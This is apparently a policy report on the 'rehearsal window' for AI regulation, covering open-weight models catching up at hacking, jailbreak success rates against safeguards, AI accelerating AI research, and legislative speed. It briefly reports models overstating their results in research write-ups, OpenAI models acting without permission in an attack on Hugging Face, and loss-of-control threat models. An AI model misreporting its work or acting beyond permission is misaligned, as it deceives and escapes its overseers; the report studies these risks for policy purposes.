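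The next such period began with OpenAI's Astra models, which took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network. The NCSC, citing AISI, put the usual lag at four to six months and expects open-weight models to have similar hacking ability by 2027, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, even likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks, given the standard of security the agency usually sees.

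The NCSC's expectation is based on past lags, which may not hold for a jump as large as the one to the Astra models. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its own figures whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. GLM-5.3 then repeated part of that jump within weeks, which is some evidence for the NCSC's view, but it is only one case.

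### Attempts to lengthen the lag

Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while the partners tested the model, then released them under a licence that allows almost any use. That delay is better than none, but many organisations need more than two weeks to install an update.

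Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to make the model worse at hacking, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain between models, reducing it from 57.5 percentage points to 48.

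There are two likely reasons why the trimming didn't achieve more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so it probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. Much of hacking is also ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, testing a guess and trying again, and a developer can't remove those skills without ruining the product. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised Moonshot for its frankness about the model's exploit ability, but noted that nobody outside the company could check the figures before the weights came out. AISI's December tests have since put the trimmed model four to five months behind the closed frontier, which is within the range AISI measured before any trimming.

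Filtering may work better in biology, where the dangerous material is easier to separate from the rest. In October AISI assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had left some data out of the initial training, and found the method "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Someone with the missing data and the skill to use it may therefore be able to restore what was left out, though a complete novice could not. Filtering also leaves no hidden knowledge in the model for a user to unlock, which is an advantage over refusal training.

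Closed developers may be unintentionally lengthening the time downloadable models take to catch up in hacking. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have been so far behind on exploits because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model's filters block exploit work, its outputs contain few exploits to copy. This is speculation, and GLM-5.3's results a month later show that the obstacle, if it exists, is not hard to overcome.

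Developers can also stop publishing weights. Alibaba launched its Qwen4-Max model in November, claimed that it rivalled the best American models and kept the weights private, Bloomberg reported. Z.ai and Moonshot made all the open-weight models that led in hacking in 2026, so a change of policy at those two companies would noticeably lengthen the lag. Raschka's figures put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind on 3 December, which suggests that without the Chinese models the general lag would have been about six months instead of three. For the lag to grow much beyond that, nearly every capable developer would have to keep its weights private, and a single one that didn't could undo the effect.

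### Safeguards on open and closed models

Open-weight models tend to have weaker safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Independent results are stronger evidence, since this is a company's comparison of its own product with a rival's.

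CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used published jailbreaks. But it never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks, which had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals from GLM-5.2 on its hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The results are compatible if the model mainly refuses requests that sound malicious, which would hardly slow down an attacker who knows to leave out the motive.

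Closed models differ in how well they resist misuse. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, reports a 2.9% chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds with GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 6.2% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In Gray Swan's public contest in November, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

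If attempts were independent, 20 tries would break Nemotron 91% of the time and Terra about 6% of the time, but 500 tries would break Terra 78% of the time. A closed model's developer can protect it from a persistent attacker by noticing the failed attempts and closing the account. Nobody monitors attempts on a copy that runs on the attacker's own machine, and an attacker who removes the model's refusals doesn't need repeated attempts.

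### Falling prices

Dangerous abilities also spread because they become cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by half roughly every three months. At that rate, an attack that costs $1,000 in computing today would cost about $77 a year from now. The estimate covers benchmarks in general, so applying this rate to hacking is a guess, though the cost is clearly falling.

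Open-weight models make cyberattacks cheaper to attempt. At the prices AISI found, a full-length attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was a weaker attacker on these networks, but on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus. The price gap is smaller at the top of the market. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

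For now, the best open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need about 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Most users have to rent machines, and the rental company could refuse a suspicious customer. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many, yet by September CAISI had rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds for hacking, an ability that only a closed model has today could be running on home computers by the end of 2027, where neither a developer nor a hosting company can see how people use it.

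## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The estimate that models as capable as today's closed models could run on home computers by the end of 2027 assumes that AI keeps improving at its present pace, as do other estimates of how long the low-stakes window will last. If models help to build their successors faster, these changes will all come sooner than estimated. If research doubled in speed, an ability that is two years away at today's pace would be one year away, and a legislature that needs 18 months to amend a rule would face what is now three years' worth of progress.

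Faster research would also bring loss of control nearer, because more capable models would arrive sooner and fewer people would understand how they work if AI did more of the building. OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category of danger in 2025 partly because it thought a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" might be impossible to remedy. Yet the first of the company's three main goals in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) includes building an automated AI researcher while finding ways to keep people involved.

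### Thresholds for AI research ability

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent or if it sustains a fivefold speed-up over 2024, for example by making an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

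Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has critical levels for AI research. In the September 2025 version, AI reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The current version, from April 2026, treats AI research and misalignment as a single area of risk. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

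Anthropic's threshold is AI that fully automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up.

| Company | Most recent published position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra scored below the company's indicative line for High on a key test (September 2026) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon reached neither level (October 2026) |
| Anthropic | The company declared the threshold met, partly on expected acceleration, though Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met it (November 2026) |

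The entry for Google comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

The test that Astra fell short on used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip. The best human solution cuts the training time by 72%. OpenAI cautions that success on such a small task doesn't show that a model could design and run the training of a frontier model.

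OpenAI's High threshold is based on how much a model helps each researcher, while Google's acceleration threshold is based on how fast AI improves as a result. A company could therefore reach the first long before the second.

### Google DeepMind's figures

In early September 2026, Google DeepMind was rumoured to be close to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. Google had not confirmed the rumours, according to an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Evidence that Google published the next month suggests they were wrong.

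Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the lab's progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the lab's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. But AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

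Heavy use of AI in coding doubled at DeepMind in five months, while the lab's rate of progress stayed the same. If writing code had been DeepMind's main bottleneck, progress should have sped up. But some of the effect may not have appeared yet, because a model released in October contains months of earlier work. AI may also have kept progress from slowing, if improvements are getting harder to find.

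In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. His statement doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, since AI can contribute a great deal to progress that is no faster than before. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. Infrastructure spending is another obvious source of the gains. Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on it in 2026, and DeepMind had attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. The October report is the stronger evidence because it contains measurements, though outsiders can't check the index behind them.

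Anthropic's leaders describe a faster change. According to ifeng, Dario Amodei wrote in September that AI progress had clearly sped up since the summer, and that an important reason was AI's growing role in building AI. Anthropic may be further along than Google. The public can't check this by comparing the two companies' data, because much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic is unpublished.

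### Why faster coding need not mean much faster progress

A lab that automates one part of its work still has to wait for the rest. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab takes 100 days to produce an improved model, in stages that follow one another. Programmers spend 30 days writing code, experiments and training runs take 40 days of computing, and researchers spend 30 days deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

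If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the 30 days become 3 and the total falls from 100 days to 73. The lab is then 100 ÷ 73, or about 1.4, times as fast as before. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 days would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.43 times. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. The table adds further improvements one at a time.

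| Days spent on | Before | Coding 10 times as fast | Computing time also halved | Judgement also 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Experiments and training | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Choosing and interpreting experiments | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 53 | 26 |
| Overall speed-up | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

Even with all three improvements, the lab falls short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. DeepMind seems closest to the second column, or somewhat behind it, because people who have to guide 88% of code changes are not coding ten times as fast.

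However, the bottlenecks can change. AI can save computing time by finding a bug before it ruins a training run, or by writing more efficient code for the chips. OpenAI tests for both abilities and thinks better debugging could speed up research dramatically. A lab can also buy more chips. Once coding and computing take less time, human judgement becomes the largest part of the work, at 30 of the remaining 53 days. If AI could take over that part too, the lab would double its speed again.

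Real research doesn't divide neatly into three stages. Epoch AI has split the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. These ratings could show which tasks are slowing down the rest, but calculating a speed-up from them would also require knowing how much time each task takes.

AI researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, said that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they seem to have been right. Most also predicted that progress would speed up significantly once AI could solve the engineering tests of the time. Some of those tests have since become too easy to be useful, but DeepMind's figures don't yet show the predicted acceleration.

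### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how much work a model can do alone is METR's time horizon, which AISI adopted for its cyber tests. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish in minutes a task that takes a person 12 hours.

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, lists METR's results up to May 2026:

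| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The rise from 30 seconds to 12 hours is a factor of 1,440, or about 10.5 doublings. Over three to four years, this works out to one doubling roughly every four months. Opus 4.6 dates from February, and developers have released much stronger models since, so 12 hours is probably too low for the best models of December.

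A research project takes weeks, so how much a model with a 12-hour horizon can contribute depends heavily on whether a person or program can tell when a step has failed. Suppose a project needs 240 hours of skilled work, split into 20 tasks of 12 hours, and the model has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right. If nobody notices its mistakes, the chance that the whole project is right is 0.5 to the power of 20, about one in a million. If somebody can reliably spot each failure and make the model try again, it needs an average of two attempts per task, or 40 in all.

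### Agents given open research questions

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their scores can't show how much they could have invented.

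The study covers a single method, and the 2% probably understates what Anthropic's technology can do, because the company deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. That limit is reported by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, who ran a broader test of their own:

1. They found researchers with two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed from what a model expects.
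2. The researchers wrote down their central question without hinting at promising approaches.
3. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips and access to the internet to write its own paper on each question.
4. The original researchers graded the agent's papers as they would a conference submission, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents' papers scored 2 and 1. The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

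The agents failed because of poor research judgement. They began with sensible ideas, much like the researchers' own first approaches, but dropped them after small and weak experiments. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few ways to detect changed data, failed, and argued that no such method could exist. One of the original researchers called this "a huge leap". The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

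A second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways, which makes it less likely that the original software caused the failures. But Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The core team includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had already argued that AI will change the world gradually. The team discloses that some members doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, and it published the reviews so that others can judge. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra and the latest Claude models, so they are much better evidence about mid-2026 than about December.

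### Whether success in mathematics carries over

Models have since done far better on some of the hardest questions in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Four days later OpenAI released AI solutions to two major open problems in optimisation, which Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

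These proofs make it hard to argue that models fail at research because they can't produce new ideas. But the mathematical problems differ from the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, because mathematicians had already stated exactly what a solution would have to prove. A computer can also check a formal proof step by step, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis, so a model can try a very large number of approaches and use the results to discard unsound steps. An AI researcher often has to decide whether a question is worth asking, or whether a disappointing result means that the idea was wrong or the experiment too small, and no program can reliably answer those questions.

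Laboratory science lies somewhere in between. In tests, about 11% of proteins designed by OpenAI's GPT-6 models bound to their targets, UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That is useful if a laboratory can test about nine designs to find one that works, but a faster model can't shorten the time each round of testing takes.

How much this difference matters depends on how AI companies make progress. Much of their work has a measurable goal, such as training a model in less time or raising its score on a test. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat human results on such goals, but acknowledge that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research instead. If measurable goals are enough, the skills that models have shown in mathematics could soon speed up AI research, even if models have poor judgement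 about open questions.

AI reviewers might also help with open questions. The reviewers in the Kirgis experiment identified many of the weaknesses the human graders found, so developers could perhaps use such reviews to train better research agents. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A test that mixed good papers with bad ones would show whether the reviewers can tell them apart.

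### How late an acceleration might become visible

Thresholds that depend on the speed of progress give little warning. OpenAI's Critical test for a fivefold speed-up is met only if the speed-up lasts for several months. If a new generation of models took four weeks, about three generations would appear in the first three months, before anyone could be sure the threshold had been met. OpenAI's other Critical test, a superhuman research agent, could give earlier warning if somebody can measure it.

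The share of code changes that need a person is another possible early sign. A fall in DeepMind's figure from 88% to 50% would suggest that human judgement was becoming less of a bottleneck, even if the index of ability had not changed. Companies don't report such information consistently. OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card.

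Senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", though they find it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Clark, who published the text, reports that the signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of progress. To act on this warning, a government would first need regular figures from every frontier developer on the time between model generations, the computing power used and how much of the work still needs people. It could require these figures now, while a badly designed reporting rule would still be easy to correct.

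## How long a rehearsal period can last

California's AI safety bill took a year to pass and take effect. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed models at hacking. A government that wants to learn from a rule while the stakes are low has to bring it into force before open-weight models catch up. If the rule would come too late, the government has to legislate faster or slow the catch-up.

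### A simple estimate

The time left in any domain has two parts:

*time left = A + L*

A is the time until a closed model has the dangerous ability, or zero if one already does. L is the time from then until somebody can first use that ability without effective safeguards. This may happen because an open-weight model catches up, people find a reliable way round a closed model's safeguards, or a thief copies the closed model's weights.

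In a round of rehearsal, lawmakers make a rule, companies apply it, officials observe what goes wrong, and lawmakers correct the rule. If a round takes R months and T months are left, a government can complete T/R rounds, rounded down.

Suppose a dangerous ability is 12 months away and will take another 6 to reach open-weight models, so the rehearsal period has 18 months left. A country that takes 12 months to pass a law, 12 to see how it works and 12 to amend it needs 36 months. By the end of the rehearsal period, its law will have been in force for six months and will not yet have been amended.

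### Dates for hacking

In cybersecurity, A is already zero for two abilities AISI has tested. The dates below come from adding 4 to 7 months, AISI's July estimate of the open-weight lag, to the month a closed model appeared.

| Ability | Closed model | Date | Plus 4 months | Plus 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a small, weakly defended network | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
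| Taking over a hardened network where nobody responds | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |

We can already check the first row. Kimi K3, whose weights were due by 27 July, completed the same weakly defended network in one of ten attempts, slightly ahead of the estimate. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's exploits in late August, within the range. But the answer depends on how reliable an attacker needs the model to be. In their assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI noted that the best closed models by then completed the network in six or seven of ten attempts.

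For the second row, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so between four weeks and four months remained on 5 December. Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months would put the date in March or April 2027. Even a ten-month lag, the longest AISI found in 2025, would put it in July.

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders, but the public doesn't get all of it. AISI published its result on the hardened network on 1 December, 89 days after the model's release. By then, 73% of a four-month lag had passed, or 42% of a seven-month lag. Defenders had some earlier warning from OpenAI, which announced in September that the model was at its Critical level, but none from a government test.

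These dates depend on several assumptions:

- The lag on tests predicts the lag in real attacks. Criminals may need months to build a working operation around a new model, which would make the dates too early. They may also get past a closed model's safeguards before an open-weight model catches up, which would make the dates too late.
- Open-weight developers can repeat a large jump as quickly as a small one. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict this.
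- Networks stay as they are. If companies patch faster and watch their systems overnight, the same model will achieve less.

The dates also cover only the first two conditions for an unrepairable failure, which are that a model has the ability and that somebody can use it freely. People can usually repair the damage done by someone who takes over a company's network. The low-stakes window in cybersecurity could therefore remain open after April 2027, which is an estimate of when one ability becomes freely available.

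### Why biology and loss of control have no comparable dates

In biology, nobody knows whether A is zero. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold. If it had, and if the lag for hacking also applies to biology, an open-weight model would have crossed the same threshold between September and December 2025. If the first model to cross it instead comes out in November 2026, the same lag would mean an open-weight model crosses it between March and June 2027. If novices fail mainly because they lack manual skill, models that only give advice might not cross the threshold for years.

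The length of the lag is also a guess. AISI warned that its figures covered only hacking and did not support conclusions about other abilities. The lag could be longer for biology, because developers can remove dangerous biological information from training data more easily than hacking skill. A biological attacker also needs physical materials, and the time it takes to get them depends little on AI.

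The calculation is different for loss of control, because L may be zero. A model can act without permission before any malicious user has access to it, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face included one that the company had not released. The rehearsal period for this danger could therefore end while a model is still being used only inside the company that developed it.

That leaves A, which is hard to estimate because no test shows when a model could escape control for good. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence are a poor substitute, because a system as capable as a person might be obedient, or badly behaved but easy to shut down. Many copies of a narrower system could also cause serious trouble in a poorly secured laboratory. Loss of control might happen anytime from 2027 to decades from now, or never, and faster AI research would bring the early end of that range closer.

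### How long governments take to make rules

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The draft had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared. Under the act as adopted in 2024, those duties applied from August 2025, and from August 2026 the Commission could fine companies that broke them. The duties therefore took effect about four years and three months after the proposal, and the power to fine followed a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

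The act shows how a rule can become outdated during this process. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Lawmakers set this threshold to cover a handful of exceptional models, but it came to cover a good part of the industry. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of publicly known models above the threshold. GPT-4 was the first, in March 2023. By June 2025, two months before the duties applied, there were 33, from 12 developers.

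California was much faster, though it needed two attempts. The governor vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as a stricter version of the law that followed, SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls California the first US state with a statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI.

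SB 53 also lets California observe what happens. According to the National Law Review, large developers must send the state a risk assessment every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public will have to wait until 2027, when the state will start publishing anonymised summaries of the incidents, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. If legislators introduce an amendment in response, and it moves as fast as SB 53 did, it will take effect in January 2028, and California's first full round will have taken three years.

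SB 53's reporting rule may already need correcting. The 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so the rule gives companies no reason to look for incidents. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in. Such a break-in may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, but even if it did, a developer that never searched its records would have nothing to report.

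New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after it was introduced. Rijo reports that the amended act applies to the same developers as California's law, those with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations. New York corrected its rule through negotiation before any company had to obey it, so nobody learned from the correction how the rule works in practice.

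The United Kingdom is the slowest of the four. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill.

The table compares these speeds with three possible periods, assuming that a government starts a new rule now and that observing a law and correcting it take about a year each. The last two rows illustrate faster methods.

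| Type of rule | Length of a round | Rounds in 4 months | Rounds in 2 years | Rounds in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law made at the EU's pace | over 6 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new law at California's pace | 3 years | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Later amendments at California's pace | 2 years | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A regulator's order | 6 months | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| A company's internal rule | 1 month | 4 | 24 | 60 |

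AI will be able to attack hardened networks within four months at the latest, according to the estimate. No legislature can complete a round of revision in that time, so governments will have to respond with the laws they already have. Two years would be enough to correct an existing Californian law once. A company can revise its rules many more times, but that doesn't guarantee better rules. OpenAI made repairs in August that failed in September.

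Counting only successive rounds is too pessimistic in one respect, because governments can also learn from different rules that run at the same time. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Once both laws are in force, officials can compare within a year how much useful detail the faster and slower reports contain, without either state amending its law. They couldn't make such comparisons if every government copied the same text.

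### Official forecasts and how they have turned out

On 22 June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). CyberScoop took this to mean that advanced hacking abilities would be broadly available within the year, despite developers' attempts to restrict access.

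On that reading, the warning soon came true, because Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about ten weeks later. But the sentence doesn't specify an event that would settle the matter. "Transforming" could refer to what models can do or to how much damage attackers cause, and there is much less evidence for the second. When the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but not in attackers' abilities.

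In January 2024 the NCSC forecast that in 2025 it was highly likely that only attackers with good training data and ample resources would make sophisticated use of AI. It was right about the kind of attacker, since a state-sponsored group ran the best-known campaign of 2025. It was less accurate about what such attackers would need, because the group used Claude, a commercial model, and so needed access to another company's AI but no training data of its own.

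In May 2025 the NCSC expected that by 2027 AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws. That ability arrived early, since by October 2026 a downloadable model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

The agency's latest forecasts run to 2028. Martin reports that the agency considers it "highly likely" (roughly 80–90% on the scale British intelligence analysts use) that attackers will by then use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. It also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency thinks attackers will "likely" (about 55–75%) use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. People can check whether these events happen, so the forecasts are more useful for planning than "months".

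AISI's misses are clearer because its estimates are numerical. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimated doubling time for the length of cyber tasks AI can complete from 8 months to 4.7. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

Models also solved Zero Energy, the hardened network, sooner than expected. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it in November, but GPT-6 Astra, which also solved it, had been on sale since early September, so the forecast was wrong by at least four months.

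Demis Hassabis's forecast for general AI has moved closer too. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In March 2025 he had said five to ten, so the near end of his range has moved from 2030 to 2028. The forecast of his co-founder Shane Legg has hardly changed. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote that the mean of his forecast for human-level AI was 2028. In November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of thinking most people can, at about 65% before 2028. It is too early to check either forecast. Both men have spent their careers building such systems, so they are well informed but also have an interest in being right.

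### Whether the misses run in one direction

British testers have repeatedly underestimated how fast models would learn to hack, so planners should probably assume that their forecast dates are too late. But three of the misses share a cause. The revised doubling time, the new models that exceeded it and the early fall of Zero Energy all reflect one acceleration in 2026, so they should not be counted as independent errors.

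Forecasters have also overestimated AI, especially what people would manage to do with it. The organisers of the Active Site laboratory trial expected about eight times as many novices with models to finish as did. OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 also proved exaggerated. Across these cases, experts seem to have underestimated how soon models would be able to do things on a computer and overestimated how soon the physical and social effects would follow.

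Selection also skews the evidence, because tests that AI models beat early are much more likely to make headlines than tests that last as long as their designers hoped. To measure the bias properly, AISI could publish a dated forecast each time it finishes a new range and report every result.

AISI now expects the acceleration in cyber abilities to continue, saying in December that "there is currently no evidence" that it would slow down. This is a reasonable default, but forecasters would also see no evidence of a slowdown shortly before one began.

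### What could lengthen the period

Restricting a model's release gives defenders time to use it first, as they did with Mythos Preview for four to five months. It may also delay open-weight rivals that train on the model's outputs, because they lose some of their training material, but it makes little difference to rivals that do their own research. On 8 September the NSA and two other US agencies accused China-based companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models by training on their outputs. If the agencies are right about the scale, stopping those campaigns could add to the lag of open-weight models, though nobody has measured by how much.

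Pauses increase A, the time until a closed model has the next dangerous ability, but they have been short. OpenAI says it stopped some training for two weeks in August and restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Two weeks is less than 2% of a three-year round of lawmaking. A single company's pause also can't add more time than its lead over the next company, because after that a rival will have the ability anyway. A two-week pause is useful for fixing a specific problem, such as a leaky test environment. To give a legislature time, all the leading developers would have to stop for a year or more.

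Stronger defences make more failures repairable and, unlike pauses and restrictions, keep their value after open-weight models catch up. The British government tried frontier models on its own networks in Project DROMOS. Martin reports that the government planned a four-week pilot but expanded it into live government systems, where the project found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The NCSC now plans a £70 million centre to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It also has £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks.

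The NCSC argues that defenders have a "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can change them, monitor them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. That is true of a bank, but less true of a hospital with a scanner that the manufacturer no longer updates. The NCSC adds that the advantage is "not a given" and needs investment. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", which organisations can't undo in the four to seven months that a lag provides.

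Governments can also shorten the round. Legislatures are slow partly because they write the details into the law itself. They can instead pass a law that lets a regulator set the details and change them quickly. The EU AI Act does this for its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the Commission can change without a new act. In California, a state department will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

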